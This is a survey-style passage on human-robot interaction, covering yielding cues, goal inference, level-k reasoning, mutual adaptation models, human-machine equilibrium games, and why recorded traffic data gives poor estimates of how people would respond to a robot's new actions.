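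When a person and a robot meet at a doorway, a wrong guess about who will go first can leave both waiting. In *Mobile Robot Yielding Cues for Human-Robot Spatial Interaction* (2021), Hetherington, Lee and colleagues showed 102 people videos of a robot coming towards them, with a doorway to one side that both needed to go through. The robot always let them go first, but it signalled this in five ways: it stopped abruptly, slowed down over the last metre, stopped and backed up 10 cm, turned away from the door, or swivelled twice towards the door, as a person might wave somebody through.

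Viewers understood the robot best when it backed up, and correctly said that they should go first 85% of the time. When it stopped abruptly or swivelled, they were right 75% of the time. When they were wrong, they would have waited for a robot that was waiting for them. Swivelling was especially awkward because viewers were among the most confident in their answers despite these mistakes.

These percentages may not carry over to real doorways. Participants didn't have to walk anywhere, and real pedestrians could correct a mistake by watching what the robot did next. The robot also yielded in all five test videos, so someone could have got every answer right by always answering "me", without understanding the robot. Because the robot always yielded, the study can't show how often people would make the more dangerous mistake of stepping in front of a robot that wasn't going to stop.

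How much harm a wrong guess does also depends on who has to correct it. Dragan describes an online experiment in which 234 people shared a route-planning puzzle with a robot avatar, each visiting some of the targets. In one condition, the robot stuck to its original plan for both of them, so a person with a different plan had to work around it. In another, the robot replanned each time the person reached a target, and the team finished significantly faster. A robot can also choose plans whose first step reveals the rest, even if another plan would be shorter. Dragan reports that people found it easier to coordinate with such a robot.

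### Do people reason in this Bayesian way?

The experiments with robots show that legible motion helps, but other explanations of how people read movement would predict this too. *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) directly tested how people infer goals, using Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes to target squares. The 95 participants in the analysis first solved puzzles themselves, then judged which of two targets another player was aiming for, sometimes before seeing any move and sometimes after a few. Some pairs of puzzles differed only in the player's decisive move, and others only in how long the player thought before making it.

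Bayesian inference described the answers well, especially when the model assumed that the player planned while playing instead of working out the whole solution first. The player's moves influenced people most, as the formula for robot motion would suggest. Thinking time, which that formula leaves out, also influenced them, particularly when the moves revealed little. A long pause was evidence of a hard goal, because participants had themselves paused at the decisive step for an average of 7.8 seconds when the goal was hard and 2.8 seconds when it was easy.

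People also did not treat the two targets as equally likely at the start. When only one target was reachable, 61% of answers favoured it before the player moved. Zhang and colleagues think people may have been responding to how complicated each solution looked, as well as to whether it existed.

Dragan reports that people read a robot's timing as a sign of how confident it is. A robot that stops for a second to compute its next move may therefore give people a false impression. A planner based only on the shape of the path would not account for this.

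The Sokoban results support the formula as an approximate description of people's judgments, but they don't show that people perform the calculation. Someone who has only learned that robots drifting left usually turn left could give similar answers. The setting also favored the theory, because participants chose between two goals the researchers had marked, in a game they had just been playing, with no risk of a collision. An office worker who meets a robot in a corridor has to think of the possible goals herself, within a second or two.

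### Guessing what the other side will guess

A robot may also infer the person's goal and choose its actions accordingly. In *shared autonomy*, for example, a person and a robot jointly control an arm. The robot infers from the person's commands what she wants to pick up, and helps her reach it. In *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the arm's motion showed users which object it had inferred they wanted. When users could see that the inference was correct, they handed over control sooner and spent 27% less effort.

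At the doorway, this leads to a regress. Whether the person should go depends on whether the robot will wait, which depends on the robot's prediction of what she will do. That prediction should take into account her prediction of what the robot will do, and so on. Bansal, Xu and colleagues (2020) call this a cyclical dependence in *A Bayesian Framework for Nash Equilibrium Inference in Human-Robot Parallel Play*. They resolve it by looking for a Nash equilibrium, as Soni and Fox do in their crossing game.

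There is often more than one equilibrium. Bansal and colleagues studied two arms that had to pick up separate blocks in a shared space. In one equilibrium, the first arm goes ahead and the second waits, and in another the roles are reversed. If each side assumes the equilibrium that suits it best, they will probably collide. Their robot therefore started by assuming a social norm, that the arm with the quickest unobstructed path goes first, and revised this expectation as it watched its partner. With simulated partners that were defensive, selfish or norm-following, it had fewer than half as many collisions as the best alternative. However, these partners came from the same kind of game-theoretic model as the robot, so they were probably easier to predict than people are.

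*Level-k reasoning* cuts the regress off after a fixed number of steps. A level-0 agent follows a simple rule without considering what others will do. A level-1 agent plays the best response to level 0, a level-2 agent plays the best response to level 1, and so on:

$$\pi_k \in \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,R(\pi, \pi_{k-1})\,\big], \qquad k = 1, 2, \dots$$

Here $R(\pi, \pi_{k-1})$ is the agent's own total reward when it follows $\pi$ and the other side follows $\pi_{k-1}$. Each agent therefore assumes that everyone else reasons exactly one step less than it does. *CHARMS* (2025), a model of driving, justifies this assumption by citing people's tendency to overestimate their own reasoning. The assumption also makes the calculation easy because, given the level-0 rule, each higher level can be computed from the one below it. Some robot training methods build simulated partners in the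 same way.

Suppose that a level-0 agent at the doorway just keeps going. A level-1 agent expects this and waits. A level-2 agent expects the other to wait, so it goes, and a level-3 agent waits again. Two level-1 agents will wait for each other, and two level-2 agents will both try to go through. Level-k reasoning can therefore account for misunderstandings that an equilibrium rules out by definition. The best-response driver that Dragan uses is close to level 1, but the driver responds to the robot's actual plan rather than to a simple rule.

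The doorway also shows why it is hard to measure how many steps of reasoning people use. Someone who waits could be at level 1 or level 3, and that encounter would not show which. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) ran into a similar difficulty when comparing pairs of people with AI agents of successive levels, because the agents' behaviour stopped changing much by level 2 or 3. In the four categories where people fell within the agents' range, they resembled the agents at this plateau, so they could have been using two or three steps of reasoning or many more. In other categories, people went beyond the agents at every level, which limited depth cannot explain.

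The same work also fitted a *cognitive hierarchy*, a variant in which each person expects others to reason at a mix of shallower levels instead of a single one. The estimate of people's average depth reached the limit of the range the researchers allowed, so the data could not determine it. For road users, *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a review, suggests that researchers could estimate the mix of levels from recordings of real traffic, but does not present this as work already done. An engineer who gives simulated pedestrians two levels of reasoning is therefore making a convenient assumption, with little evidence about how people reason around robots.

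People may also seem to be reasoning deeply about a robot when they are remembering what it did before. The office worker who walks down the middle of the corridor acts like a level-2 agent, who goes ahead because she expects the robot to wait. She could expect this because she remembers that it braked yesterday, without reasoning about what it predicts she will do.

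## How do people and robots adapt to each other over repeated rounds?

People can remember what a robot did more easily than they can work out what it predicts, but their memory is limited. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) presents the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, in which a person looks back over only a few recent rounds and, in each new round, either keeps doing the task their own way or switches to the robot's.

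In their main example, a person and the two-armed robot HERB carry a table through a doorway. HERB works better facing the door, because its forward-facing sensor can then detect the door. A new partner doesn't know this and may want to turn the table the other way. If the two try to turn the table in opposite directions, it doesn't move.

### A person with a short memory

A *mode* is one complete way of doing the task, here turning the table clockwise or anticlockwise. The model takes the person's current mode, $\mu_H$, to be the one she has used most often in the last $k$ rounds, and the robot's mode, $\mu_R$, to be the one it has used most often:

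$$\mu_H = \arg\max_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{k} [\mu_H^{i} = \mu], \qquad \mu_R = \arg\max_{\mu} \sum_{i=1}^{k} [\mu_R^{i} = \mu]$$

Here $\mu_H^i$ is the mode she used $i$ rounds ago, and each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. She then switches to $\mu_R$ with probability $\alpha$ and stays with $\mu_H$ with probability $1-\alpha$. Nikolaidis and colleagues call $\alpha$ the person's *adaptability*, which ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who switches at once. The full model also includes a small chance of some other action, which the examples below ignore.

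If a person has an adaptability of 0.3 and the robot keeps insisting on its way of turning the table, the chance that she is still turning it her own way is 0.7 after one decision, 0.7² after two, and 0.7³, or about 0.34, after three. The chance that she has gone along with the robot at least once by then is therefore 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. She may still not have settled on the robot's way. If $k$ is 3 and she has tried it only once, she has still used her own way more often.

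The robot doesn't know $\alpha$ when it meets somebody new. It starts with equal belief in five possible values and updates this belief by Bayes' rule after each of her actions:

$$b'(\alpha) \;\propto\; P(a_H \mid \alpha)\; b(\alpha)$$

The robot learns nothing about the person's $\alpha$ from the first disagreement, because she has not yet seen what the robot is trying to do. After that, the robot treats every refusal as evidence that her $\alpha$ is low.

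| What the person has done | α = 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Chance she switches next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing informative yet | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Refused once | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 0% | 25% |
| Refused twice | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Refused three times | 64% | 27% | 8% | 1% | 0% | 12% |

Insisting has two effects: it may bring her round, and it shows how adaptable she is. It also costs time. The robot's planner weighs these against each other using its belief about $\alpha$, the reward for each way of carrying the table, and the discount factor $\gamma$. A simplified version shows how. Let the better way be worth 1 and the worse way 0.8, let a single agreement finish the task, and let every lost round reduce the reward by a tenth. If the robot knew $\alpha$ and insisted until the person followed, it could expect

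$$V = \alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\gamma V \quad\Rightarrow\quad V = \frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, this comes to 0.81, slightly more than the 0.8 the robot would get by giving in. When adaptability is below about 0.29, the robot does better by giving in. In one of the simulations by Nikolaidis and colleagues, the robot gave in to a completely stubborn partner after two steps.

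The memory length $k$ also matters. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set $k$ to 1, and in 23% of cases the person and the robot kept swapping modes, like two pedestrians who sidestep the same way. The robot would switch to the person's mode just as she switched to the robot's. When she went back to her original mode, the robot had just used that mode, so it inferred that she was following it. With $k = 3$, it could detect that she had returned to her usual choice. A longer memory describes people better in this situation, but the number of states the planner has to consider grows exponentially with $k$.

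### Who gave in, and whom they trusted

Nikolaidis and colleagues tested the robot online with 69 people in the United States. Participants said which way they wanted to carry the table, then clicked buttons to turn it and watched a video of the result. The table started slightly turned towards the worse position, to make that option look closer. The researchers excluded anyone who already preferred the robot's way, since they had nothing to adapt to.

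One group worked with a robot that always insisted, and another with the robot that estimated their adaptability. A third group did *cross-training*, in which the person and the robot swap roles so that the robot can learn the person's preference. Of the people who worked with the robot that estimated adaptability, 13 of 23 (57%) adopted the better way, compared with 6 of 23 (26%) after cross-training. Part of this gap comes from the design, because a robot that has just learned someone's preference is unlikely to push for anything else.

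The robot that always insisted got everybody to adapt, since the table wouldn't move otherwise, but people trusted it less than the robot that estimated their adaptability. This difference was only just significant (p = 0.048), and people were about equally satisfied with both robots. People also trusted the robot that estimated their adaptability not much less than the cross-trained one, where "not much less" meant within half a point on a five-point scale.

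Nikolaidis and colleagues expected that people who had refused to adapt would trust the robot more after it gave in to them, and would then be more willing to follow it. In a second experiment, 43 people did the task four times, and halfway through, the researchers erased what the robot had learned about them. Trust rose among those who had refused, but only 13% of them, about three people, adapted in the second half. These participants had also become more confident in their own ability, and the researchers suggest that people who had refused expected the actions that had worked before to work again.

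The researchers then tried a different task, in which a person and a robot meet in a hallway and have to pick opposite sides. When 65 people did only this task, 48% changed sides for the robot. Another 58 people carried the table first. Of those who had refused to adapt with the table, 79% refused again in the hallway, and one explained, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Those who had adapted with the table split evenly between changing sides and refusing in the hallway.

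The model treats $\alpha$ as a fixed trait, but this answer suggests that people become less adaptable once they learn that the robot gives in. Nikolaidis and colleagues propose this as a hypothesis for later work, and the slow variable $\phi$ in Mun and colleagues' model also describes it, as a belief about whether the robot will give way. If the hypothesis is right, a robot that preserves trust by complying with stubborn partners also teaches them to stay stubborn. The evidence is weak, because behaviour in the first task explained only about 12% of the variation in the second, and some people may have been stubborn in both regardless of what the robot did. A group whose robot never gave in during the first task would have helped to separate these explanations.

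Refusing also took little effort in these experiments, because participants only had to click a few times and did not have to hold up a real table while the robot pulled the other way.

### Learning what the robot can do

People may change what they do with a robot without copying its plan. Someone who sees a robot knock over a bin will move the bin next time, but she won't know about the robot's other weaknesses. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) calls this *partial adaptation*.

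The model represents the task as a table of rewards, with a row for each robot action and a column for each human action. Both sides receive the same reward. The robot knows the whole table, but the person starts with a mistaken version of it. She always plays the best response according to her own version, and each time the robot takes an action, she learns the true rewards in that row with probability $\alpha$. So $\alpha$ describes how likely she is to learn rather than how willing she is to comply.

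In their experiment, a person and a robot cleared a table together three times. The person could put two cups in a blue bin, move the bins and empty the bottles. The robot could pick up bottles, but it had two faults that participants didn't know about. It couldn't see a green bin standing in its way and could push the blue bin off the table, and it was too weak to lift the far bottle when that was full of water. The rewards are the numbers of objects that end up in bins:

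| Robot's action | Person clears the cups | Also moves the bin | Also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearest bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

At first, the person has no reason to do more than clear the cups, so a robot that tries to pick up both bottles in the first round earns nothing. But its failure shows her that one of them is too heavy. With $\alpha = 0.9$, she empties that bottle with probability 0.9 in the second round and 0.99 in the third. The robot's expected total is therefore 0 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 7.56, compared with 6 for doing nothing in all three rounds.

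The comparison robot used a *complete adaptation* model, in which a person who learns anything learns the whole table. Its planner started with the nearest bottle, which earns 1 instead of 0, and moved on to both bottles in the second round. Under this model, the plan should earn 1 + 3.6 + 3.96 = 8.56. But if seeing the bin fall teaches people only about the bin, the second round earns nothing and the expected total is 1 + 0 + 3.6 = 4.6.

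Sixty people from a university campus took part. Teams with the partial-adaptation robot earned 42% more than teams with the comparison robot when the robot had to infer what people had learned. They earned 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round what they would do next and entered the answer. The calculation above implies an advantage of 64%. The measured advantage was smaller partly because some people had time to spare and emptied the bottle without having seen the robot fail, and partly because only 73% had learned to empty it by the second round, not 90%, though everyone had by the third.

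In simulations with random reward tables, the advantage shrank as the number of rounds grew, because people eventually learned everything. The value of $\alpha$ will also differ between groups. The experimenter helped these participants by telling them that the robot's motors had exceeded their torque limits and explaining what torque was. The comparison covers only rewards, so it doesn't measure whether people trust a robot less when it fails on purpose.

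### Sudden shifts between stable patterns

Both models assume that engineers can list the possible modes or actions in advance. Emma van Zoelen, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, instead studied how people and robots cooperated when nobody had told them how. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 18 people each crossed a space with a robot on a leash, either leading it or letting it lead. A hidden operator controlled the robot. Each team started with 60 points, lost one every second, and gained ten for every virtual object it picked up. Only the robot had the objects' locations, and only the person could see the way to the goal, so having the same partner lead throughout was not the best strategy.

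The researchers identified four kinds of interaction from videos: stable situations, sudden adaptations, gradual adaptations and *active negotiations*, in which the two sides work out who will lead. In *Becoming Team Members*, van Zoelen and colleagues then replaced the operator with a virtual robot that learned by reinforcement learning. They listed 38 kinds of behaviour related to adaptation, of which 9 were stable situations and 29 were sudden adaptations. Sudden adaptations often followed a new guess about the partner or a discovery about how it behaved.

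These are counts of kinds of behaviour, not of how often each occurred, so they don't mean that three quarters of what people did was sudden. But a third study, with a physical learning robot, also suggested that adaptation is often sudden. In her dissertation, *Human-Machine Co-Learning*, van Zoelen (2025) concludes that co-adaptation is usually not gradual. Teams settle into what she calls a *collaboration pattern* for a while, then shift abruptly to another, often because something has happened in the task.

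In the Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model, people also jump from one mode to another, but averaging over a group can hide these jumps. In a large group of people with an adaptability of 0.3, the share who have followed an insistent robot at least once rises smoothly over the first three rounds, from 30% to 51% to 66%, even though each person who switched did so abruptly, between one round and the next. The decline in yielding over 36 encounters in Sagheb and colleagues' driving simulator could likewise be an average of many sudden changes. In the model, a person is equally likely to switch in every round of disagreement, whereas van Zoelen's participants often switched because they had noticed something.

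van Zoelen also argues that a machine doesn't need a formal model of its human partner to adapt properly. Her learning robots had none. They adjusted their behaviour by trial and error, and the patterns that people followed appeared in the robots' learned policies as well. This shows that such adaptation is possible, but not that it works as well as adaptation with a model. People and robots often drifted away from a pattern that was working, and some teams never performed well. There is also a middle way, in which a robot learns a compact summary of its changing partner from experience.

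Another possible cause of the drifting is that people and robots couldn't talk about the patterns they had found. In a later experiment, van Zoelen let people describe a successful pattern to a virtual agent through an on-screen form, so the agent could reuse it. Teams with the form improved their performance more over time than teams without it, though not in more complex situations. People also rated the collaboration much more highly. But they began to direct the agent, which ended much of the mutual adaptation.

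### Two adapting sides as a game

When a person and a robot both keep adjusting, each one's best action depends on what the other does, and it isn't obvious how they will end up behaving. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) used game theory to predict the outcome and tested the predictions on people in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*. Chasnov and colleagues published a journal version in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

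In their game, the person chooses a number $h$ and the machine chooses a number $m$. Each has a cost to keep low:

$$c_H(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125}$$

$$c_M(h,m) = \tfrac{1}{2}m^2 + h^2 - hm$$

The numbers have no meaning outside the game. Chasnov and colleagues chose them so that different theories predict clearly different outcomes.

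At a *Nash equilibrium*, which Soni and Fox also used for their crossing game, each side's action is the best response to the other's. To find it, set the slope of each cost to zero while keeping the other side's action fixed. For the machine, $\partial c_M / \partial m = m - h = 0$, so its best response is to copy the person, $m = h$. For the person, $\partial c_H / \partial h = h - \tfrac{1}{3}m + \tfrac{2}{15} = 0$, so her best response is $h = \tfrac{1}{3}m - \tfrac{2}{15}$. Both hold only if

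$$h = \tfrac{1}{3}h - \tfrac{2}{15} \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = m = -0.2$$

In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one side leads and the other follows. The follower plays its best response, and the leader takes this into account when choosing. If the person leads, she knows that the machine will copy her, so she can put $m = h$ into her own cost before looking for its lowest point:

$$c_H(h,h) = \tfrac{2}{5}h^2 - \tfrac{4}{25}h + \tfrac{12}{125}, \qquad \tfrac{4}{5}h - \tfrac{4}{25} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h = m = 0.2$$

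Leading reduces the person's cost from 0.144 to 0.080, while the machine's cost stays at 0.02. The machine can also lead, as when a car plans its actions by assuming that the driver will make the best response to them.

| Outcome | Person's action | Machine's action | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
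| Each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Best outcome for the machine | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Best outcome for the person | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |

### Three ways for the machine to adapt

Chasnov and colleagues recruited 20 people online for each of three experiments. Participants moved a cursor from side to side to set $h$ and tried to keep a bar on the screen as short as possible. The height of the bar showed their current cost. They couldn't see what the machine was doing.

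In the first experiment, the machine reduced its own cost by *gradient descent*, that is, by repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers it. With these costs, each step moves the machine part of the way towards the person's current action:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m - \eta\,(m - h) = (1-\eta)\,m + \eta\,h$$

Each person completed two 40-second trials at each of seven adaptation rates $\eta$, in random order. At a rate of 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and at a rate of 1 it copied the person immediately. As the rate increased, people's actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. At the slowest rate, their actions differed significantly from the Stackelberg prediction but not from the Nash prediction, and at the fastest rate the reverse was true.

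People didn't need to reason about the machine to become leaders in this sense. When the machine copies every movement immediately, the bar already includes its response, so anyone who looks for the shortest bar will find the Stackelberg point. The same search finds the best response to the machine's current position when the machine hardly moves. The office worker who walks down the middle of the corridor may be leading in a similar way, because the robot gives way so reliably that she experiences its braking as a consequence of her own choice.

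In the second experiment, the machine built a simple model of the person. It played a rule in which its action depended on hers, shifted the rule slightly in the next trial, and compared how far each of them had moved. If $h$ and $m$ are the typical actions in the first trial and $h'$ and $m'$ those in the second, the estimate of her reaction is

$$\tilde{L}_H = \frac{h' - h}{m' - m}$$

For a machine that begins by copying the person, theory predicts a value of −0.2, meaning that if the machine's action ends up 0.1 higher, the person's ends up 0.02 lower. The machine then switched to the rule that would be best if the person kept reacting this way, and measured again. After ten rounds, the rules had shifted significantly towards the point where each side correctly anticipates the other's reactions, but the actions had not.

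The machine's estimates agreed with theory throughout, but this shift benefited the person and harmed the machine. In the table, the machine's cost at the predicted end point is more than twice its cost when it just copied her. Correctly estimating how she reacted to the current rule did not prevent this, because she adapted again when the rule changed. Models of people fitted to a single robot policy have the same weakness.

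In the third experiment, the machine didn't estimate the person's reactions at all. It played $m = Lh$ in one trial and a slightly steeper rule in the next, looked at which had given it the lower cost after she had responded, and adjusted $L$ in that direction. If the machine plays $m = Lh$, the person's cost near $h = 0$ changes at a rate of

$$\tfrac{2}{15} - \tfrac{22}{75}L$$

At $L = \tfrac{5}{11}$ this is zero, so she can't shorten the bar by moving away from $h = 0$, and $m$ is then 0 as well, which is exactly the machine's goal. She has found her best position, but the machine selected the rule that makes it best.

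People's actions moved from the Stackelberg point towards the machine's optimum, and by the end the machine's costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible value. The final rules still differed from the predicted $\tfrac{5}{11}$. The machine did not have the person's cost function and only needed to repeat the game and track its own cost. Chasnov and colleagues warn that algorithms may need limits where a machine's goals conflict with people's.

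A machine can use similar experiments to help a person. In *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025) gave a person and a machine the same cost function, $\tfrac{1}{2}h^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}m^2$, but only the person could see it. The machine had to find the minimum, $(0, 0)$, by observing the person.

Suppose the machine initially guesses that the person's best action is 0.4 and its own is 0.5. It first holds its action at 0.5, and she moves to 0, which corrects its guess about her. In another trial, it responds to her action $h$ with $m = h - 0.4 + 0.5$. She now does best at $h = -0.05$, which puts the machine at 0.05, its new guess for its own best action. In theory, the remaining error then halves each time the machine repeats the procedure. The machine's guesses consistently approached the optimum in tests with 80 people in the simplest version and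 20 in each of three versions with more dimensions.

### From a bar on a screen to a physical robot

People in all these games were good at minimizing a cost that researchers assigned and continuously displayed, but changing the display changed the result. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the first experiment with up to two dimensions for each side and 30 people in each version. When people saw only their current cost, machines that adapted faster again shifted play from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. Another group saw a small map around the cursor of what nearby positions would cost if the machine stayed where it was. Their actions followed the same trend but were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium.

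The map probably encouraged people to treat the machine as fixed. People could treat a real robot the same way, because they can easily see where it is but not how it will respond. Someone looking for a gap beside a robot in a corridor may not consider that the gap will change once she moves. Whether she ends up leading would then depend on both what she notices and how fast the robot adapts.

In a real encounter, there is also no bar showing the person's cost. The office worker cares about getting to the post room, about not being hit, and perhaps about not looking silly, and nobody knows how she weighs these against each other. Isa and colleagues consider the prescribed cost a key limitation of their experiments. They note that their algorithm could run on a robot without knowing the person's cost, but there would then be no baseline for judging the result. They see better prospects in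 assisted walking, for example with an exoskeleton, because people are known to minimize the energy they use and researchers can measure it from their breathing.

Work on physical assistance partly supports this. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people did a tracking task while an algorithm estimated how much weight they gave to staying on target. The estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when they took an active part, and fell rapidly when they followed instructions to be passive. The researchers call the stable state an *apparent* Nash equilibrium, because it is an equilibrium only if their model of the person is right. The estimate could therefore be steady and still differ from the weight the person actually gave to staying on target.

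Time is another obstacle, particularly for a robot that meets people only briefly. The machine in the third experiment compared pairs of 20-second trials, each with 1,200 measurements, and needed 20 trials in all. A delivery robot that meets the same worker once every working day would need four weeks for 20 encounters, and each would give it little more than one noisy result. The worker's habits could change for other reasons during those weeks. A robot could pool data from many people, but it would then learn about the average person, and Nikolaidis and colleagues found that individuals differ widely in how readily they adapt.

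People may also refuse to treat an encounter with a robot as an optimization problem. Chasnov and colleagues' participants couldn't see the machine act, so they had no reason to find it pushy or unfair. In Nikolaidis and colleagues' hallway experiment, people could see the robot's goal. Of those who had adapted to the robot in the table task but did not give way in the hallway, 29% said they were on the correct side and the robot would eventually move.

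## Why is it not enough to learn a human model from recordings?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided how the robot would behave and watched what people did. Engineers who build human models more often start from recordings of everyday traffic. Behaviour cloning can turn these into a model that predicts people's movements well. But to choose a robot's actions, the model must predict how people would respond to each option, and recordings are a poor source of that information.

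### Few recordings contain a robot

Most pedestrian datasets show people walking among other people. Agrawal and colleagues, who recorded passers-by near robots for PeRoI, counted the trajectories that a robot had influenced in their own dataset and two older ones:

| Dataset | Trajectories | Robot-influenced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 750 | 0 | 0% |
| JRDB | 1,786 | 28 | 1.6% |
| PeRoI | 18,669 | 3,071 | 16.4% |

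The count for PeRoI probably overstates how much data it has on reactions to robots. A robot was present in 3,208 of its trajectories, but the published rates of avoidance and approach suggest that people visibly responded in only about 1,080 of them, or 6% of the dataset. About 90 of those responses were to a moving robot.

When responses are this rare, a model can score well without capturing them. Agrawal and colleagues tested versions of the *social force model*, which treats a pedestrian as pulled towards a goal and pushed away from obstacles and other people. Adding a push away from the robot reduced the average error on PeRoI only from 1.118 m to 1.117 m, although it helped more on JRDB. Their own version, which learns each force with neural networks, reduced the error on PeRoI to 0.744 m. But it also reduced the error by 23% on ETH, where there was no robot, so much of the improvement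 may come from a better model of ordinary walking.

There is more data from roads. The dataset behind *MotionLM* (2023), a traffic prediction model from Waymo, has 103,000 scenes of real driving, each 20 seconds long, in which many cars, cyclists and pedestrians react to each other. But even this many recorded reactions are not enough for a robot to predict how people will react to it.

### Seeing a merge and making one

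Suppose that of 100 drivers on a motorway, 50 always yield to a car that merges in front of them and 50 never do. People joining the motorway are good at telling them apart, perhaps because drivers who yield leave a larger gap. They merge in front of 45 drivers who yield and only 5 who don't. Drivers therefore yield in 90% of the recorded merges. A robot that merges in front of every driver will find that only 50% yield.

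The 90% is correct as a description of what happens when people choose to merge. The mistake is to use it for a robot that chooses differently. Let $m$ stand for a merge, $y$ for yielding and $k$ for the kind of driver. *Conditional prediction* asks how often drivers yield in the cases where somebody merged:

$$P(y \mid m) = \sum_k P(y \mid m, k)\,P(k \mid m) = 1 \times 0.9 + 0 \times 0.1 = 0.9$$

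*Interventional prediction* asks how often they would yield if somebody merged regardless of who was coming, which statisticians write as $do(m)$:

$$P(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_k P(y \mid m, k)\,P(k) = 1 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

The drivers behave the same way in both formulas, and only the mix of drivers differs. If the recordings showed everything the merging drivers had noticed, an engineer could estimate each kind of driver's response separately and correct the mix. Recordings usually don't show all of this, and a million more merges by the same people would only confirm the 90%. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) similarly warns that, in recent driving models, feeding in the robot's planned action is not enough to identify how others would respond to an action that nobody took.

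Conditional prediction can also go wrong when there is only one kind of driver. In *Interventional Behavior Prediction*, Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka (2022) simulated two cars approaching each other's path, each 15 m from the collision point, with the human's car at 8 m/s and the robot's at 5 m/s. The robot planned to accelerate hard. They first estimated the human's response from simulations in which both cars followed the same model of a normal driver and the robot's car happened to accelerate this way. The human always yielded. When they instead made the robot accelerate regardless of what the human did, the human sometimes failed to yield, and braked much later when he did yield.

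The reason is that a normal driver who is behind usually accelerates like this only if the other car has already slowed down, so the acceleration is evidence of earlier braking, not its cause. Tang and colleagues compare the conditional prediction to the behaviour of a driver who knows the robot's plan in advance.

Tang and colleagues found the same leak in Trajectron++, a prediction model, on real driving data. The model received the recording car's path for the next six seconds, and they measured how much each two-second part helped it predict what other road users did in the first two seconds. The later parts of the path could not have affected what those road users did in that time, yet they accounted for about 40% of the average improvement in the road users' predicted final positions. Closing the channel through which the model used this information reduced that contribution to zero.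 It also made the model look worse on one standard score, the probability it gave to people's true paths. The leaking model beat a model without the car's path by 13.4%, while the corrected one beat it by only 4.8%.

*MotionLM* shows the same conflict between accuracy and usefulness. Its score for predicting another road user was 0.395 without the first car's path, 0.410 when it received that path step by step, and 0.427 when it received the whole path at once. But many of the extra correct predictions make no sense as reactions to that path. In recordings, for example, a car waiting behind another moves forward only after the car ahead has gone. If the model receives a waiting autonomous car's whole plan to move forward, it will therefore predict that the car ahead is about to leave. The planner will then treat it as safe to drive into the space where that car is still standing.

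The step-by-step version avoids this mistake because each prediction can depend only on what has already happened. But it would still predict 90% yielding on the motorway, because the kind of driver is still hidden.

Newer work has begun to test for such leaks. In simulated traffic, an engineer may instruct one car to cut in, and the other cars may react too early if the simulator gives them access to the instruction. *CaFe* (2026) checks for this by running a scene twice, with and without the instruction, while keeping the random numbers and the instructed car's path the same. The other cars see the same movements both times, so they should behave the same.

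It is harder to check whether a model predicts the right response to a new action. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) examines what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had braked earlier, but covers only about a second after the change, when other drivers have had little time to react. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates videos of how traffic would respond to a planned manoeuvre. For manoeuvres recorded in the Waymo data, its predicted positions for other road users were off by 1.03 m on average, compared with 1.14 m for the best alternative.

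If nobody drove the manoeuvre, there is no true response to compare the prediction with. Wang and colleagues also asked people which of two videos showed better reactions, and the raters preferred ReactDrive in 96% of 623 comparisons. This is good evidence that the reactions look believable. But a driver who yields and a driver who doesn't can both look believable, so such ratings can't show whether 50% or 90% of drivers would yield. ReactDrive also uses the whole planned path to predict the reaction at every moment, so it could have the leak that Tang and colleagues found.

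*BranchDrive* (2026) obtains the missing outcomes by rerunning the same scene in a driving simulator with different actions. Because the other cars are also simulated, the results show how the simulator's traffic responds rather than how real people would. The gymnasium experiments with real people provide data closer to what a robot needs, but far less of it than a traffic dataset.

### How a new robot changes the data

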